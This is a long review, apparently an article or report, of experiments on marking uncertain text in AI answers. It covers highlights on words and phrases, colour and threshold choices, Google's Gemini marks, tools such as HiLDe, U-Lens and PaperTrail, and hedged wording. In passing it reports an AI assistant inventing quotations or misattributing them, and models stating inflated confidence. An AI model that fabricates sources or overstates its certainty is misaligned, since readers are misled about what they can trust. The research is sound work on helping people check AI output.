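Agreement rose by 5.6 points with marked words, which is close to the limit of what the experiment could detect. The 95% confidence intervals are 62.6% to 72.2% for plain text and 68.2% to 77.8% for marked words. These intervals alone imply a margin of error of about 7 points either way on the difference, so the true effect could be zero. The researchers' statistical model gives p ≤ 0.05, but that is a lenient threshold here because they took ten measurements on each question and compared three displays with plain text, making 30 comparisons. Even if the displays had no effect, one or two of these would probably fall below 0.05 by chance.

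Six of the 30 did so, which is too many to dismiss them all as luck. Five of the six concern the single score or the scored steps. The sixth is the effect of word marks on agreement, and no other measure clearly supports it.

The evidence is even weaker for wrong answers alone. Each group judged 192 of them, so the rise in agreement from 51.7% to 57.3% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The finding that word marks raise agreement with wrong answers depends on the rise across all answers and the lack of any sign that wrong answers were an exception.

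A table in the paper gives different figures from the text. In the table, agreement with wrong answers rises from 47.2% with plain text to 58.3% with marked words, an increase of 11 points instead of 6. Agreement with right answers rises from 82.0% to 88.1%. These figures would suggest that marking words is harmful rather than merely unhelpful. However, the table's confidence intervals are narrower than 192 answers would normally produce, which suggests that the table includes some people whom the main analysis left out. The figures in the text fit the reported sample better.

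The lack of a difference in accuracy is also uncertain. The researchers chose the number of participants to detect a doubling of the odds of an outcome such as a correct answer, which would have meant a rise from 65.7% to about 79%. The experiment would probably have missed a 5-point improvement in accuracy, which would matter to a company with millions of users.

A cleaner test would calibrate one set of scores and show them in the same colours for words, for steps and for the whole answer. Any difference between the groups would then be much easier to attribute to granularity. With four wrong answers per person, the test would also need roughly 310 people in each group, instead of 48, for an 80% chance of detecting a 5.6-point rise in agreement with wrong answers.

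## How should the marks look, and what do readers conclude from unmarked text?

The medical experiment changed both the unit marked and the look of the display, so it could not show which mattered. Designers have to choose both, along with the number of colours, whether to show numbers, and the threshold for marking text. Interviews and rating experiments suggest that people like marks on phrases or lines, in a few shades, without clutter. There is much less evidence that any of these choices helps them catch errors. Designers also have to consider unmarked text, because some readers assume it is correct.

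### Whole answers, phrases or single words

After their three programming tasks, the 30 participants in the Codex experiment discussed pictures of five other designs with Vasconcelos and colleagues. Most participants disliked the design that replaced the marks with a single score for the whole program. One saw little difference between 80% and 90%, and another pointed out that they would still have to debug code with any score below 100%. A third would probably throw away low-scoring code and start again, which would be wasteful if the code had only one small fault.

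Marks on single tokens were more popular but could be hard to interpret. One participant noted that code depends on what comes before and after it, so a doubtful token might mean the whole function is wrong. Some participants suggested marking whole lines instead, or blocks of code that each do one job.

Zhang and colleagues make a similar case for prose, using the sentence "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901". The correct year is 1903. In their illustration, scoring the whole sentence gives an uncertainty of 0.52, which doesn't show the reader which part to check. Scoring each token marks "physicist" as somewhat uncertain, because the word is hard to predict even though it is correct. Scoring each claim gives 0.08 for "Polish physicist", 0.12 for "the Nobel Prize" and 0.81 for "1901", so the reader can see that the year is the part to check.

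*Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) compared highlighting phrases with highlighting single terms in two experiments, each with 104 IBM employees. Participants read a question, an AI answer and a source text they were told to treat as accurate. In the first experiment, the question was which films Beyoncé had starred in and with whom, and about half of the answer was wrong. In the second, some participants read a medical question and the others read a human resources question.

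Participants first rated the plain answer, then saw it in six designs, which marked either phrases or terms in one of three styles. Each phrase or term had a score for how well it agreed with the source. One style coloured every part on a scale from red to green, another coloured only the parts that scored below a threshold, and the third tagged every part with its numerical score.

In the table, trust and ease of checking are average ratings from 1 to 7. The last column gives the average rank among all seven displays in the second experiment, where 1 is best.

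| Display | Trust, first experiment | Trust, second | Ease of checking, first | Ease of checking, second | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 2.63 | 2.75 | 4.29 | 4.81 | 5.14 |
| All phrases coloured | 3.31 | 3.67 | 4.74 | 5.03 | 2.56 |
| Doubtful phrases coloured | 3.22 | 3.38 | 4.53 | 4.58 | 3.62 |
| Phrases with numbers | 3.21 | 3.55 | 4.38 | 4.51 | 3.56 |
| All terms coloured | 3.62 | 3.34 | 4.72 | 4.23 | 3.94 |
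| Doubtful terms coloured | 3.49 | 3.18 | 4.88 | 4.44 | 4.02 |
| Terms with numbers | 3.54 | 2.94 | 4.32 | 3.57 | 5.16 |

People trusted the system more with marks on terms in the first experiment and with marks on phrases in the second. Marks on terms also scored above plain text for ease of checking in the first experiment but below it in the second. Do and colleagues suggest that the second experiment may have had too many marked terms. The Beyoncé answer had only 10 scored terms, while the medical answer had 17 and the human resources answer had 39. Even in the first experiment, 53% of participants said they preferred phrases and 27% preferred terms. But one wrong word in a phrase lowers the score of the whole phrase, so in the Curie sentence, "won the Nobel Prize in 1901" might all turn red because of the year.

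### Shades and numbers

In one of the pictures that Vasconcelos and colleagues showed programmers, the strength of the shading varied with the level of doubt. Several programmers liked this, and one said it would help them decide where to start in 100 lines of code. Shading of this kind also lets readers choose their own cut-off, since they can check the strongest marks first and stop when they run out of time.

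Another picture showed the exact probability when the user pointed at a mark. Almost everyone rejected it. One programmer called it "horrible" and said they would spend at most a minute on a suggestion, so they would not work out what the numbers meant.

The IBM employees disliked numbers mainly when there were many of them. In the second experiment, the rating for ease of checking was 3.57 with a number on every term, well below the 4.81 for plain text. Numbers on phrases made no detectable difference to that rating, and people ranked this design about as highly as colouring only the doubtful phrases. An exact figure can also make a score seem more precise than it is. Because the scores may be wrong, Do and colleagues propose showing ranges.

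Many colour-blind people have trouble telling apart the red and green ends of the scale used in these experiments. Do and colleagues recommend different end colours or added shading for real products.

### Thresholds, controls and reasons

Marking even slightly uncertain text produces clutter. "I don't want to see a sea of color in front of me," one programmer told Vasconcelos and colleagues. Participants suggested adjusting the sensitivity with a slider or with buttons for a few fixed levels. If a suggestion was highly uncertain throughout, they would rather not see it at all. They generally disliked a design that recalculated the marks as they typed, and some wanted to trigger the recalculation with a button instead.

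Many also asked for the reason behind each mark so they could work out what was wrong with the code. Some had trouble with the idea of uncertainty and took every mark to mean an error. One of them found it "kind of weird" that the AI would point out its own mistakes.

A slider reduces clutter, but it also changes how much a reader can rely on the unmarked text. The human judgements that Zhang and colleagues collected for SpanUQ show by how much:

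| Share of spans marked | Share of unmarked spans that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 20% | 10.5% |
| 40% | 7.8% |
| 60% | 6.3% |

Even with three fifths of the spans marked, about 1 in 16 of the unmarked spans would be wrong. Someone who turns the sensitivity down sees fewer marks, but the text contains the same errors. A designer could reduce the risk that readers assume unmarked text is correct by showing, next to the sensitivity slider, an estimate of how much of that text is wrong at each setting.

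### Does colouring every phrase help?

In the second IBM experiment, people ranked colouring every phrase significantly ahead of all the other displays. People in both experiments also trusted answers coloured this way more than plain text. Do and colleagues therefore recommend this display where user preference matters most, and they conclude that it makes answers easier to check.

The evidence that colours make answers easier to check is weak. The rating rose from 4.29 to 4.74 in the first experiment (p = 0.03), but this was one of six comparisons with plain text. In the second, it rose from 4.81 to 5.03, which could easily be chance (p = 0.27). Everyone also saw the plain version first, so familiarity with the answer could alone have made it seem easier to check. Neither experiment detected a difference in trust or ease of checking between colouring all phrases and colouring only the doubtful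 ones.

The experiments did not measure whether people caught more errors, since participants did not have to find a mistake or decide whether to use the answer. They estimated the answer's accuracy only once, before they saw any marks, and most already had doubts. In the first experiment, 87 of the 104 participants rated its accuracy at the midpoint or lower, as did 91 in the second.

The scores were also far more accurate than a real tool could provide. Do and colleagues set them by hand in the first experiment and calculated them in the second by comparing the answer with a correct version. A real tool would have no correct version for comparison, so it would colour some false phrases green.

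It is unclear whether the extra trust was deserved. Half of the Beyoncé answer was wrong, yet every design increased trust in the system that wrote it. Perhaps people gave the system credit for showing its errors. Do and colleagues suggest that the marks moved people's trust in the right direction, because those who had first rated the answer as accurate trusted the system less after seeing the marks, while the others trusted it more. But only 17 people in the first experiment and 13 in the second had given those high ratings. People who give an unusually high rating also tend to give a lower one next time, even without seeing any marks.

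### Coloured underlines on quotations

A smaller experiment recorded both what people did and how they rated the display. In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 26 creative professionals, including film-makers and journalists, to develop climate stories with an AI assistant that drew on 162 research documents and quoted from them. Each person used two versions for 20 minutes each.

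Both versions had numbered badges that opened the source documents. The second version also underlined quotations in green, yellow or red, depending on how closely the wording matched the source. Clicking a quotation opened the source at that passage.

Average trust was 5.11 out of 7 with the underlines and 4.58 without them (p = 0.036). People moved the pointer over citations an average of 3.46 times each without the underlines and 21.35 times with them, which Xu and colleagues interpret as much greater engagement with checking. But 525 of the 555 cases in the underlined version involved the underlines, which the other version did not have. Pointing at the badges, which both versions had, fell from about 90 cases to 30. Some people probably just moved the pointer across an underlined quotation while reading it.

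People opened 2.58 sources on average with the underlines and 1.77 without, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.256). Visits of under 30 seconds increased significantly, from 0.35 to 1.31 per person. However, the short and long visits reported for the version without underlines add up to 0.97, while its total is 1.77, so some records may be missing.

The colours seem to have directed attention. Among the 18 people who pointed at both kinds of underlined quotation, low-confidence ones averaged 3.24 pointer visits each and high-confidence ones 0.86. This comparison leaves out anyone who never pointed at a low-confidence quotation, so the typical difference may be smaller.

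The warnings were also accurate. Xu and colleagues reviewed all 84 quotations underlined in yellow or red and found that 79 were wrong, mostly because the AI had invented the quotation or credited it to the wrong source. That is a precision of 94%, compared with 51% for SpanUQ when it marked a fifth of the spans. Software can compare a quotation with a document much more easily than it can judge whether a claim is true.

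The researchers did not review the roughly 1,250 green quotations, so how many contained errors is unknown. Green could also cover quotations whose wording matched only approximately, and dropping the word "not" from a long sentence would barely change the match. They also did not measure whether participants noticed the 79 bad quotations, so the study shows that participants paid more attention to doubtful text but not that they were better at detecting errors.

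### What unmarked text means

Several programmers told Vasconcelos and colleagues that they assumed unmarked code was correct. One said, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted". An unmarked word may have an uncertainty score just below the threshold for highlighting, but people used to spell-checkers would naturally assume it is correct.

The SpanUQ figures give a rough idea of how risky it is to assume that unmarked text is correct. According to Zhang and colleagues, a typical answer contains about 15 spans. If the tool marks the three most doubtful, 12 remain, each with a 10.5% chance of being wrong, so the unmarked text would contain 1.3 errors on average. If errors occurred independently, about three answers in four would have at least one unmarked error. Even if a better model got only 1% of the unmarked spans wrong, about one answer in nine would have one. Errors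 probably cluster in certain answers, which would make both proportions somewhat lower.

Unmarked errors are likely to be hard to catch, because they include false statements that a model generates with high confidence and repeats when asked again.

A highlight cannot show that something is missing, such as the special case that the Base 7 program did not handle. Programmers raised this limit in the interviews. It applies to prose too. If an answer lists four real side effects of a drug but omits the most dangerous one, it contains no wrong word to mark.

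Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest marking places where code may be missing with notes in the margin or faint text in the gap, but they did not test either. The software would first have to predict the omission. An edit model might learn to do this from records of where programmers added new lines, which the tally in the Codex experiment did not use.

It is unclear how much the belief that unmarked text is correct affects what people do. The edits in the Codex experiment showed no sign that people neglected unmarked code, but the code reviewers whom Tufano and colleagues studied mostly stayed near the comments. Neither experiment set out to test this. Researchers could test it directly by planting errors in unmarked text and counting how many people find them, with and without marks elsewhere on the page.

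### What Google's marks meant

Google introduced its double-check marks in September 2023, when its chatbot was still called Bard. Each colour and the lack of one had a specific meaning, according to a help page that Google still had online in October 2024:

| Appearance | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Green | A search found content that was probably similar |
| Orange | A search found content that was probably different, or nothing relevant |
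| No mark | There was too little information to evaluate the statement, or it was not meant as a fact |

A true but obscure statement could therefore turn orange, just like one that other websites contradicted. Unmarked text was even more ambiguous, since it included both friendly remarks and factual statements that Google could not evaluate. The check also skipped tables and computer code, so incorrect drug doses in a table would have stayed unmarked.

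Users could easily misunderstand this system. The explanation appeared in a pop-up only when they clicked "Understand the results", according to *Google Gemini*, a page in Microsoft's design guidance. Green depended on what a web search had found, but a news report in The Star, *'Double check': Google's chatbot Bard can now fact-check its answers* (2023), said it marked the parts Bard was "very sure about".

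Google seems to have removed the marks since then. In October 2026, the help page had a new title and no longer mentioned them. Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps* describes only a Sources button, which appears on some answers and opens a panel of links. Google's list of Gemini help pages in late November 2026 included no page about the coloured marks. Users can still follow any links Gemini provides, but they have to decide for themselves which statements to check.

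### Colour everything or only the problems?

The best argument for colouring everything is that readers cannot tell whether the tool checked an unmarked statement and found no problem, skipped it, or failed to run at all. Colouring the statements that passed would remove that doubt. The IBM employees liked this design, and in the car experiment, red and green marks together worked about as well as red alone.

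But if a tool has only one threshold and scores every statement, the green marks add no information, because a reader who sees only the red marks already knows that everything else scored better. The green marks do reassure readers, which is harmful when the score is wrong. Suppose a model assigns high confidence to the false statement that Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in 1901. A tool that marks only problems would leave the year unmarked, while one that colours everything would make it green, like the correct parts of the sentence. People may be less likely to check a green error than an unmarked one, but none of these experiments measured this.

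Colouring everything also adds clutter. The storytelling experiment had about 15 green underlines for every yellow or red one. Participants rated information overload slightly higher with the coloured version (2.88 out of 7, compared with 2.15), although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.066). The programmers said they would rather see no marks when the tool had little doubt.

The choice should depend on where the score comes from. If a tool has compared a statement with a source, a green mark can offer more than plain text by linking to the relevant passage. The label should say "matches the source" rather than "correct", because sources can be wrong. One of the storytellers called the assistant's answers about hydrogen misleading, and another complained that its sources were outdated.

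If the score reflects only the model's own uncertainty, a green mark gives readers no evidence to open, so it is safer to mark only the problems. With either kind of score, text the tool has not checked should look different from text that passed, for example by being grey.

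## Does it help to add alternatives, explanations or evidence to a highlight?

A highlight alone shows people where to look, but not what might be wrong or what to do about it. In *Investigating Explainability of Generative AI for Code through Scenario-based Design* (Sun et al., 2022), programmers thought that highlights on doubtful lines would guide their attention but would not be enough. Many wanted the AI to stop at a doubtful point and let them resolve it, for example by choosing from "did you mean" options or typing a replacement. They also wanted to test the doubtful code interactively.

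Researchers have since built tools that add this kind of content. In small experiments, programmers wrote safer code with HiLDe, and readers checked AI answers faster with U-Lens. A third tool, PaperTrail, lowered people's trust in the AI but did not detectably change how much of its text they kept. None of these experiments included a group that saw the same marks without the added content, so it is hard to tell whether the marks or the added content helped.

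### How HiLDe chooses what to mark

*HiLDe* shows programmers other tokens the model could have written at points where it was uncertain, and explains how each would change the code. It is a working add-on for the code editor Visual Studio Code, whereas Vasconcelos and colleagues had earlier shown programmers a picture of a design with alternatives.

Suppose a programmer asks for a function that registers a new user, and the model writes a line that hashes the password with an algorithm called SHA-256. Hashing scrambles the password so that the website does not have to store the original. But SHA-256 is fast, so a thief who steals the database can try a huge number of guesses. HiLDe handles this line in five steps:

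1. At each token, the tool keeps the model's runner-up tokens as well as the one it chose. For the name of the hash function, these include "md5" and "scrypt".
2. The model continues the code from each runner-up to the end of the line, which gives a preview of what that choice would have produced.
3. A smaller model, GPT-4.1 nano, compares each preview with the original. It writes a short explanation, labels the change "significant", "minor" or "incorrect", and scores its importance from 0 to 1. A change to security is significant, a new variable name is minor, and a call to a function that does not exist is incorrect.
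4. The tool adjusts the probabilities of the runners-up according to the importance score and recalculates the entropy. The researchers call the result "corrected entropy".
5. The tool highlights the tokens with high corrected entropy in red, using darker shades for higher values.

When the programmer opens the highlight on the hash function, a list shows that MD5 is less secure and that scrypt needs a lot of memory, which makes passwords harder to guess. If the programmer picks scrypt, the model rewrites the following code to match.

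The correction reduces false alarms on variable names and also addresses a second weakness of plain entropy, which gives a popular but insecure function a low score because it appears so often in the model's training data. The researchers don't give a formula for the adjustment, but a simple version would multiply the probabilities of the alternatives below the top choice by a weight that grows with importance, then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. The numbers below are invented.

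| | Variable name | Hash function |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen token | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Probabilities of two runners-up | 0.30, 0.20 | 0.03, 0.02 |
| Entropy | 1.03 | 0.23 |
| Weight on the runners-up | 0.1 | 10 |
| Corrected entropy | 0.37 | 0.88 |

With a threshold of 0.5, plain entropy would highlight the variable name, while corrected entropy would highlight the hash function. The method still depends on a better token being among the runners-up and on the smaller model detecting that the difference matters. It also needs token probabilities, which many commercial services no longer return.

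### Did programmers write safer code?

The researchers tested HiLDe with 18 people, 16 of them students. On average, participants rated their knowledge of software security at 2.1 out of 5. Each person did two tasks with HiLDe and two with an ordinary assistant built on the same model. The ordinary assistant had no highlights or explanations, but people could browse up to five complete versions of each suggestion. The four tasks were storing a password and a secret key in a database, reading a file from a restricted folder, writing random numbers to a file, and storing a name typed by a user. The researchers chose tasks on which the model was likely to write insecure code but did not tell participants to focus on security.

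| Measure (average) | HiLDe | Ordinary assistant | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities | 2.67 | 3.89 | 0.01 |
| Time before accepting a suggestion, in seconds | 76 | 36 | < 0.001 |
| Time per task, in minutes | 8.6 | 6.6 | 0.053 |
| Rated trust in AI-written code | 3.39 | 3.72 | 0.02 |
| Rated confidence in own solution | 4.4 | 4.5 | 0.8 |

People left 31% fewer vulnerabilities in their code with HiLDe, and they made 71% of the 42 deliberate security repairs while using it. The researchers describe trust as higher with HiLDe, but the averages they report are lower. Ratings of mental workload did not differ detectably, although three participants sometimes found the highlights or the number of options overwhelming.

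Running the code would not have revealed these problems. The programs passed all the supplied tests in 70 of the 72 tasks, whichever assistant people used. Participants felt about as confident with HiLDe as without it, even though their code still contained several vulnerabilities.

The list of alternatives mattered in the password task, where the ordinary assistant suggested only SHA-256 and every solution written with it hashed the password insecurely. When browsing several complete suggestions, five participants took a repeated pattern as a sign that it was correct, and one described it as "the only true way to do this".

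A list of alternatives can also lead people to stop looking too early. In the restricted-folder task, many people with HiLDe chose an alternative that blocked one way out of the folder. None chose the function that would also have blocked symbolic links, shortcuts that can point to files elsewhere. With the ordinary assistant, one participant fixed the whole problem after reading the documentation. This single case is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the finding in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* that people did fewer outside checks when the display included scored reasoning steps.

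The experiment probably overstates how much HiLDe would help in ordinary programming, because the tasks contained security problems and the developers had slightly tuned the smaller model's instructions towards security. The tasks also do not show whether people would waste time on highlights in code that was already secure. Choosing an alternative could also undo edits the user had already made further down in the code. To limit this, the tool generated ten continuations and kept the one closest to the existing code, but some participants still lost edits and did not bother to restore them.

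*TokenScope* (Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) describes an open-source tool that also lets users replace a token and see how the program would have continued. The tool keeps the versions as branches of a tree and can average uncertainty over an expression, a line or a block of code. Unlike HiLDe, it does not pick out the alternatives that matter, so users have to do that themselves. The paper reports no test with users, so there is no evidence yet on whether the tool helps them find errors.

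### A ranked list of things to check

For prose, *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns doubtful passages into a ranked list of items to inspect. An item can be a word, a sentence, a longer passage, or two statements that seem to conflict, for example that an object was observed in 1054 and that it was first detected in 1968.

A small statistical model ranks the words, sentences and passages by estimating the chance that each is factually supported. It uses six signals, including the highest token uncertainty and the average gap between the two most likely tokens. The score for conflicting statements is a language model's confidence that the conflict is real. Clicking an item opens a card that explains what might be wrong, what evidence would help and what to do next, such as searching the web or asking another model.

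Mei and colleagues asked 18 people to check AI answers before passing them to a teammate. Each person worked on two answers, one with U-Lens and one with a simpler display that used the same statistical model to label every sentence as having low, medium or high support. People had to make exactly five checks on each answer, so they could not verify everything.

| Measure (average) | U-Lens | Sentence labels | p-value |
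|---|---|---|---|
| Total time, in minutes | 22.3 | 28.8 | < 0.05 |
| Checks spent on correct text (of 5) | 0.13 | 1.75 | < 0.001 |
| Right judgements after checking | 72.5% | 62.5% | not significant |
| Quality of the final note to the teammate (0 to 5) | 3.59 | 2.75 | < 0.05 |
| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 5.56 | < 0.01 |
| Effort (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 5.06 | < 0.05 |

People worked faster with U-Lens, found the task less demanding and wasted far fewer checks on correct text. The 10-point difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but accuracy per check understates the benefit because correctly confirming a true statement counts as much as catching an error.

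The published averages allow a rough count of the errors people caught. An average of 1.75 wasted checks, meaning checks of correct text, is possible with 16 people but not with 18, so two people are probably missing from these figures. The other 16 made 80 checks with each display. With U-Lens, 58 judgements were right and only 2 checks were of correct text, so people correctly identified at least 56 errors, or 3.5 each. With sentence labels, 52 checks were of errors. If people judged these as accurately as they judged correct text, they identified about 32 errors, or 2 each.

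The marks in the experiment may have been unusually accurate. When Mei and colleagues tested their statistical model on other answers, 19% of the items were unsupported and the model's AUROC was 0.73. If the scores followed bell curves, about 40% of the ten highest-ranked items in a typical answer would contain errors. In the experiment, however, 92% of the items that people inspected with U-Lens contained errors. The researchers had screened the answers for length, readability and number of errors, and participants used their own judgement, but it is unclear whether these factors explain the gap.

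The experiment had too few marks on correct text to show whether explanations make people doubt it needlessly. Half the participants said the cards changed or increased their suspicion of an item. That helps when the item is wrong, but a plausible explanation of how an item might be wrong could also persuade someone to reject it when it is correct.

Several participants worried about the text U-Lens left unmarked. One said that if an error appeared there, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Another spent extra effort looking for problems the tool might have missed. Zhang and colleagues raise the same concern about SpanUQ and recommend telling users that low uncertainty does not guarantee that a statement is correct.

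### Matching claims to evidence

U-Lens suggests how a statement might be wrong, but the user still has to find the evidence. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that compares an AI answer with a set of research papers. It splits both into claims, matches them and shows the supporting passages. It also lists relevant claims that appear in the papers but not in the answer, which ordinary highlights cannot show.

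The study compared PaperTrail with ordinary citations that opened the quoted passage when clicked. Twenty-six researchers and engineers at NASA used a chatbot to ask about four papers on Mars exploration. They edited one AI-written draft of about 300 words with each display. One draft compared the papers, and the other defended one of them against critical reviewers.

| Measure (average) | PaperTrail | Source citations | p-value |
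|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 3.68 | 4.22 | 0.015 |
| Reliance (1 means no edits) | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.313 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1 to 7) | 4.05 | 4.27 | 0.525 |
| Usability | 4.48 | 5.05 | 0.026 |

People trusted the AI less when they used PaperTrail, but they kept about as much of the AI's text. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest three reasons. Learning a complicated interface may have left people with less energy for editing. Some may have trusted PaperTrail to warn them of problems, which would have offset their doubts about the AI. The tool may also have reassured some people and alarmed others, so the effects cancelled out.

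Time pressure probably contributed. The researchers advised people to spend about 20 minutes on each task, and the tool took around 90 seconds to answer a new question. More than half the participants mentioned the lack of time. One said they "depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint".

Martin-Boyle and colleagues' measure of reliance could also have hidden a benefit. They counted how many words people changed, ignoring common words such as "the". If a text had 180 other words, correcting five wrong numbers would lower the reliance score only from 1 to 0.97. Rewriting a paragraph for style would lower it much more, even if every error remained. The researchers did not assess whether the edits improved the text.

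PaperTrail also checked the chatbot's answers, not the draft people were editing. Participants had to ask a useful question, examine the evidence for the answer and then work out what it meant for the draft. This makes the experiment a weak test of whether detailed evidence helps people correct the text it refers to, though it does show that such evidence can lower trust.

### Do the gains come from the marks or the added content?

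Participants using HiLDe got highlights, alternatives and explanations together. The alternatives clearly helped with repairs, since participants made 91% of their security repairs with HiLDe by choosing one. The highlights also helped people find the alternatives. One participant noticed a highlight on "scanf", a C function that can read more text than the program has room for, then opened the list of alternatives and switched to a safer function. Highlights alone might also have prompted some people to look up the code, since they could use a web browser during the tasks.

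In the U-Lens study, people saw marks in both conditions, but only U-Lens marked words as well as sentences. The statistical model was better at ranking words (AUROC 0.72) than sentences (0.65), and most participants said they used the ranked list, scores and highlights to decide where to start. The drop in wasted checks therefore probably came mainly from more precise, ranked marks. The cards better explain why people were faster once they had chosen how to check an item, taking 159 seconds with U-Lens and 211 with sentence labels. Ten participants said the tool helped them word a question or know what to look for.

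Separating the effect of the marks from that of the added content would take four groups: no help, marks only, added content only, and both. In a test of HiLDe, the marks-only group would see the tool's highlights but no alternatives. The content-only group could open alternatives for any token but would see no highlights.

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, tested marks and added content separately, though not together. They asked 73 English speakers who knew little Spanish to judge whether Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to share with a neighbour. Half of the 20 translations were safe. People judged each translation without help and then again with one of four kinds of help:

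| Help | Right decisions | Changed from right to wrong | Stayed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights on likely errors | 64.7% | 10.0% | 25.6% |
| Explanation written by a language model | 69.3% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Translation back into English | 71.6% | 7.2% | 21.1% |
| Questions answered from the original and the back-translation | 76.5% | 7.8% | 15.3% |

Every kind of help except highlights significantly improved people's decisions. This was a hard test for highlights, because they appeared on Spanish text that participants could barely read, while everything else was in English. The result shows that highlights are of little use to people who cannot judge the highlighted text, which could also include beginners looking at code or patients reading about a drug.

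Explanations, which gave people the model's own assessment of the translation, led them to abandon a right decision more often than any other kind of help. Yet people rated explanations as helpful as the table of questions and answers, which let them compare the two sets of answers and decide for themselves (4.39 out of 5 for both).

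## Do hedged wording, sources or leaving text out work better than highlights?

Instead of highlighting uncertain text, a tool can hedge its answer with words such as "I'm not sure, but", link to sources, or leave out the uncertain parts. Only two experiments seem to have tested highlights directly against alternatives like these. In one, a fixed warning on every answer helped on one of two tasks, while highlights helped on neither. In the other, people judged facts better when the tool removed or blurred false statements than when it highlighted them. Separate studies tested hedges and sources with other tasks and models, so comparisons with highlights are less direct.

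### Saying "I'm not sure"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges on 404 people in the United States. Participants answered the same eight yes-or-no medical questions as in the later experiment on marked words. They could search the web, and three of the four groups also saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of which were wrong. One of these three groups saw no hedges, while the other two saw hedges on half of the answers, worded in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems like") and impersonally for the other ("It's unclear, but it seems like"). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other.

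| Measure | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Wish to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges lowered agreement by 6 points and raised accuracy by 9, and both effects were statistically significant. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. But the two kinds of hedge did not differ detectably on either measure, so the experiment does not show that first-person hedges work better. Only first-person hedges made people less keen to use the system.

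A hedge placed at random is unrelated to whether an answer is right, so it can help only by making people check. People in the first-person group reported doing their own web search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. The benefit also depended on how often the AI was wrong. The next table shows how often people answered correctly in each case.

| Kind of hedge | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
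|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

If the AI were right 90% of the time, these figures would put users' accuracy at 87.3% without a first-person hedge and 85.5% with one. Impersonal hedges would lower it from 88.6% to 79.6%. So when a model is usually right, hedges, like highlights, have to appear mainly on wrong answers to help users.

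When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the first-person group were also more accurate (43.6%) than people who never saw a hedge (33.0%). The researchers did not test this difference, and the two figures come from separate statistical models. If the difference is real, hedging some answers made people more careful about the rest. By contrast, some of the programmers who saw highlights assumed unmarked code was correct.

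In the later experiment on the same questions, marking single words raised agreement with the AI instead of lowering it. This may be because a hedge applies to the yes or no that people need, while a marked word can be anywhere in the answer. However, agreement rates differed by more than 13 points between the two experiments even among people who saw plain answers, so this is weak evidence that hedges work better.

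Readers can understand a hedge without a colour key, and it shows them that the conclusion itself is in doubt. But a hedge at the start of a long answer doesn't show which part to check. Readers can also misunderstand why the system hedges. Most participants took the hedges to mean that the system had trouble answering, but a few thought it was avoiding liability or trying to seem more human.

### Matching the words to the model's confidence

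In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of matching wording to the model's confidence. They asked 301 people to estimate the chance that answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o were right. With the models' usual explanations, participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. People's estimates had an AUROC of about 0.59, where guessing gives 0.5, compared with at least 0.74 for the models' own probabilities.

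Other participants saw explanations that described the model as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". The researchers showed each wording regardless of the model's actual confidence, then kept only the cases where the two matched. In those cases, people's estimates were closer to the AI's real accuracy and separated right answers from wrong ones better than with the usual explanations. This held for all three models, but it is a simulation because nobody used a tool that matched its wording to its confidence.

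Matched wording did not help people answer the questions themselves. The multiple-choice questions covered specialist subjects, and people chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions. A hedge can show people that an answer is doubtful, but they still need a way to find the right one. Participants in the medical experiment could search the web, which is probably why hedges raised their accuracy.

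A long explanation can weaken the effect of a hedge. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident in answers with longer explanations, even though the extra text did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

Developers also cannot count on models to hedge well on their own. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews earlier findings that models hedge little and inconsistently. In one study it cites, models explaining their reasoning stated an average confidence of 94%, regardless of how good the explanation was. A tool could instead add hedges based on a separate uncertainty score, but these would be only as accurate as highlights based on the same score.

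A system that hedged its answers would also have to choose its phrases carefully. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers with different openings. The rate was 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 4% for "I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's". All the published rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so the gap between "fairly" and "pretty" may be due to chance. The 4% is more worrying, because "I'm not 100% sure" is literally true even when an answer has a 90% chance of being right, but almost nobody would rely on an answer with this opening. The "maybe" probably contributed to the low rate.

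### A fixed warning compared with highlights

As of early December 2026, no published experiment seems to compare highlights with hedges based on the model's uncertainty about each answer. The closest is *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), which compared highlights with a warning that never changed. The experiment had 400 participants and two tasks: answering difficult reasoning questions from the LSAT (a US law school admission test) and estimating how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. Participants answered on their own, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again.

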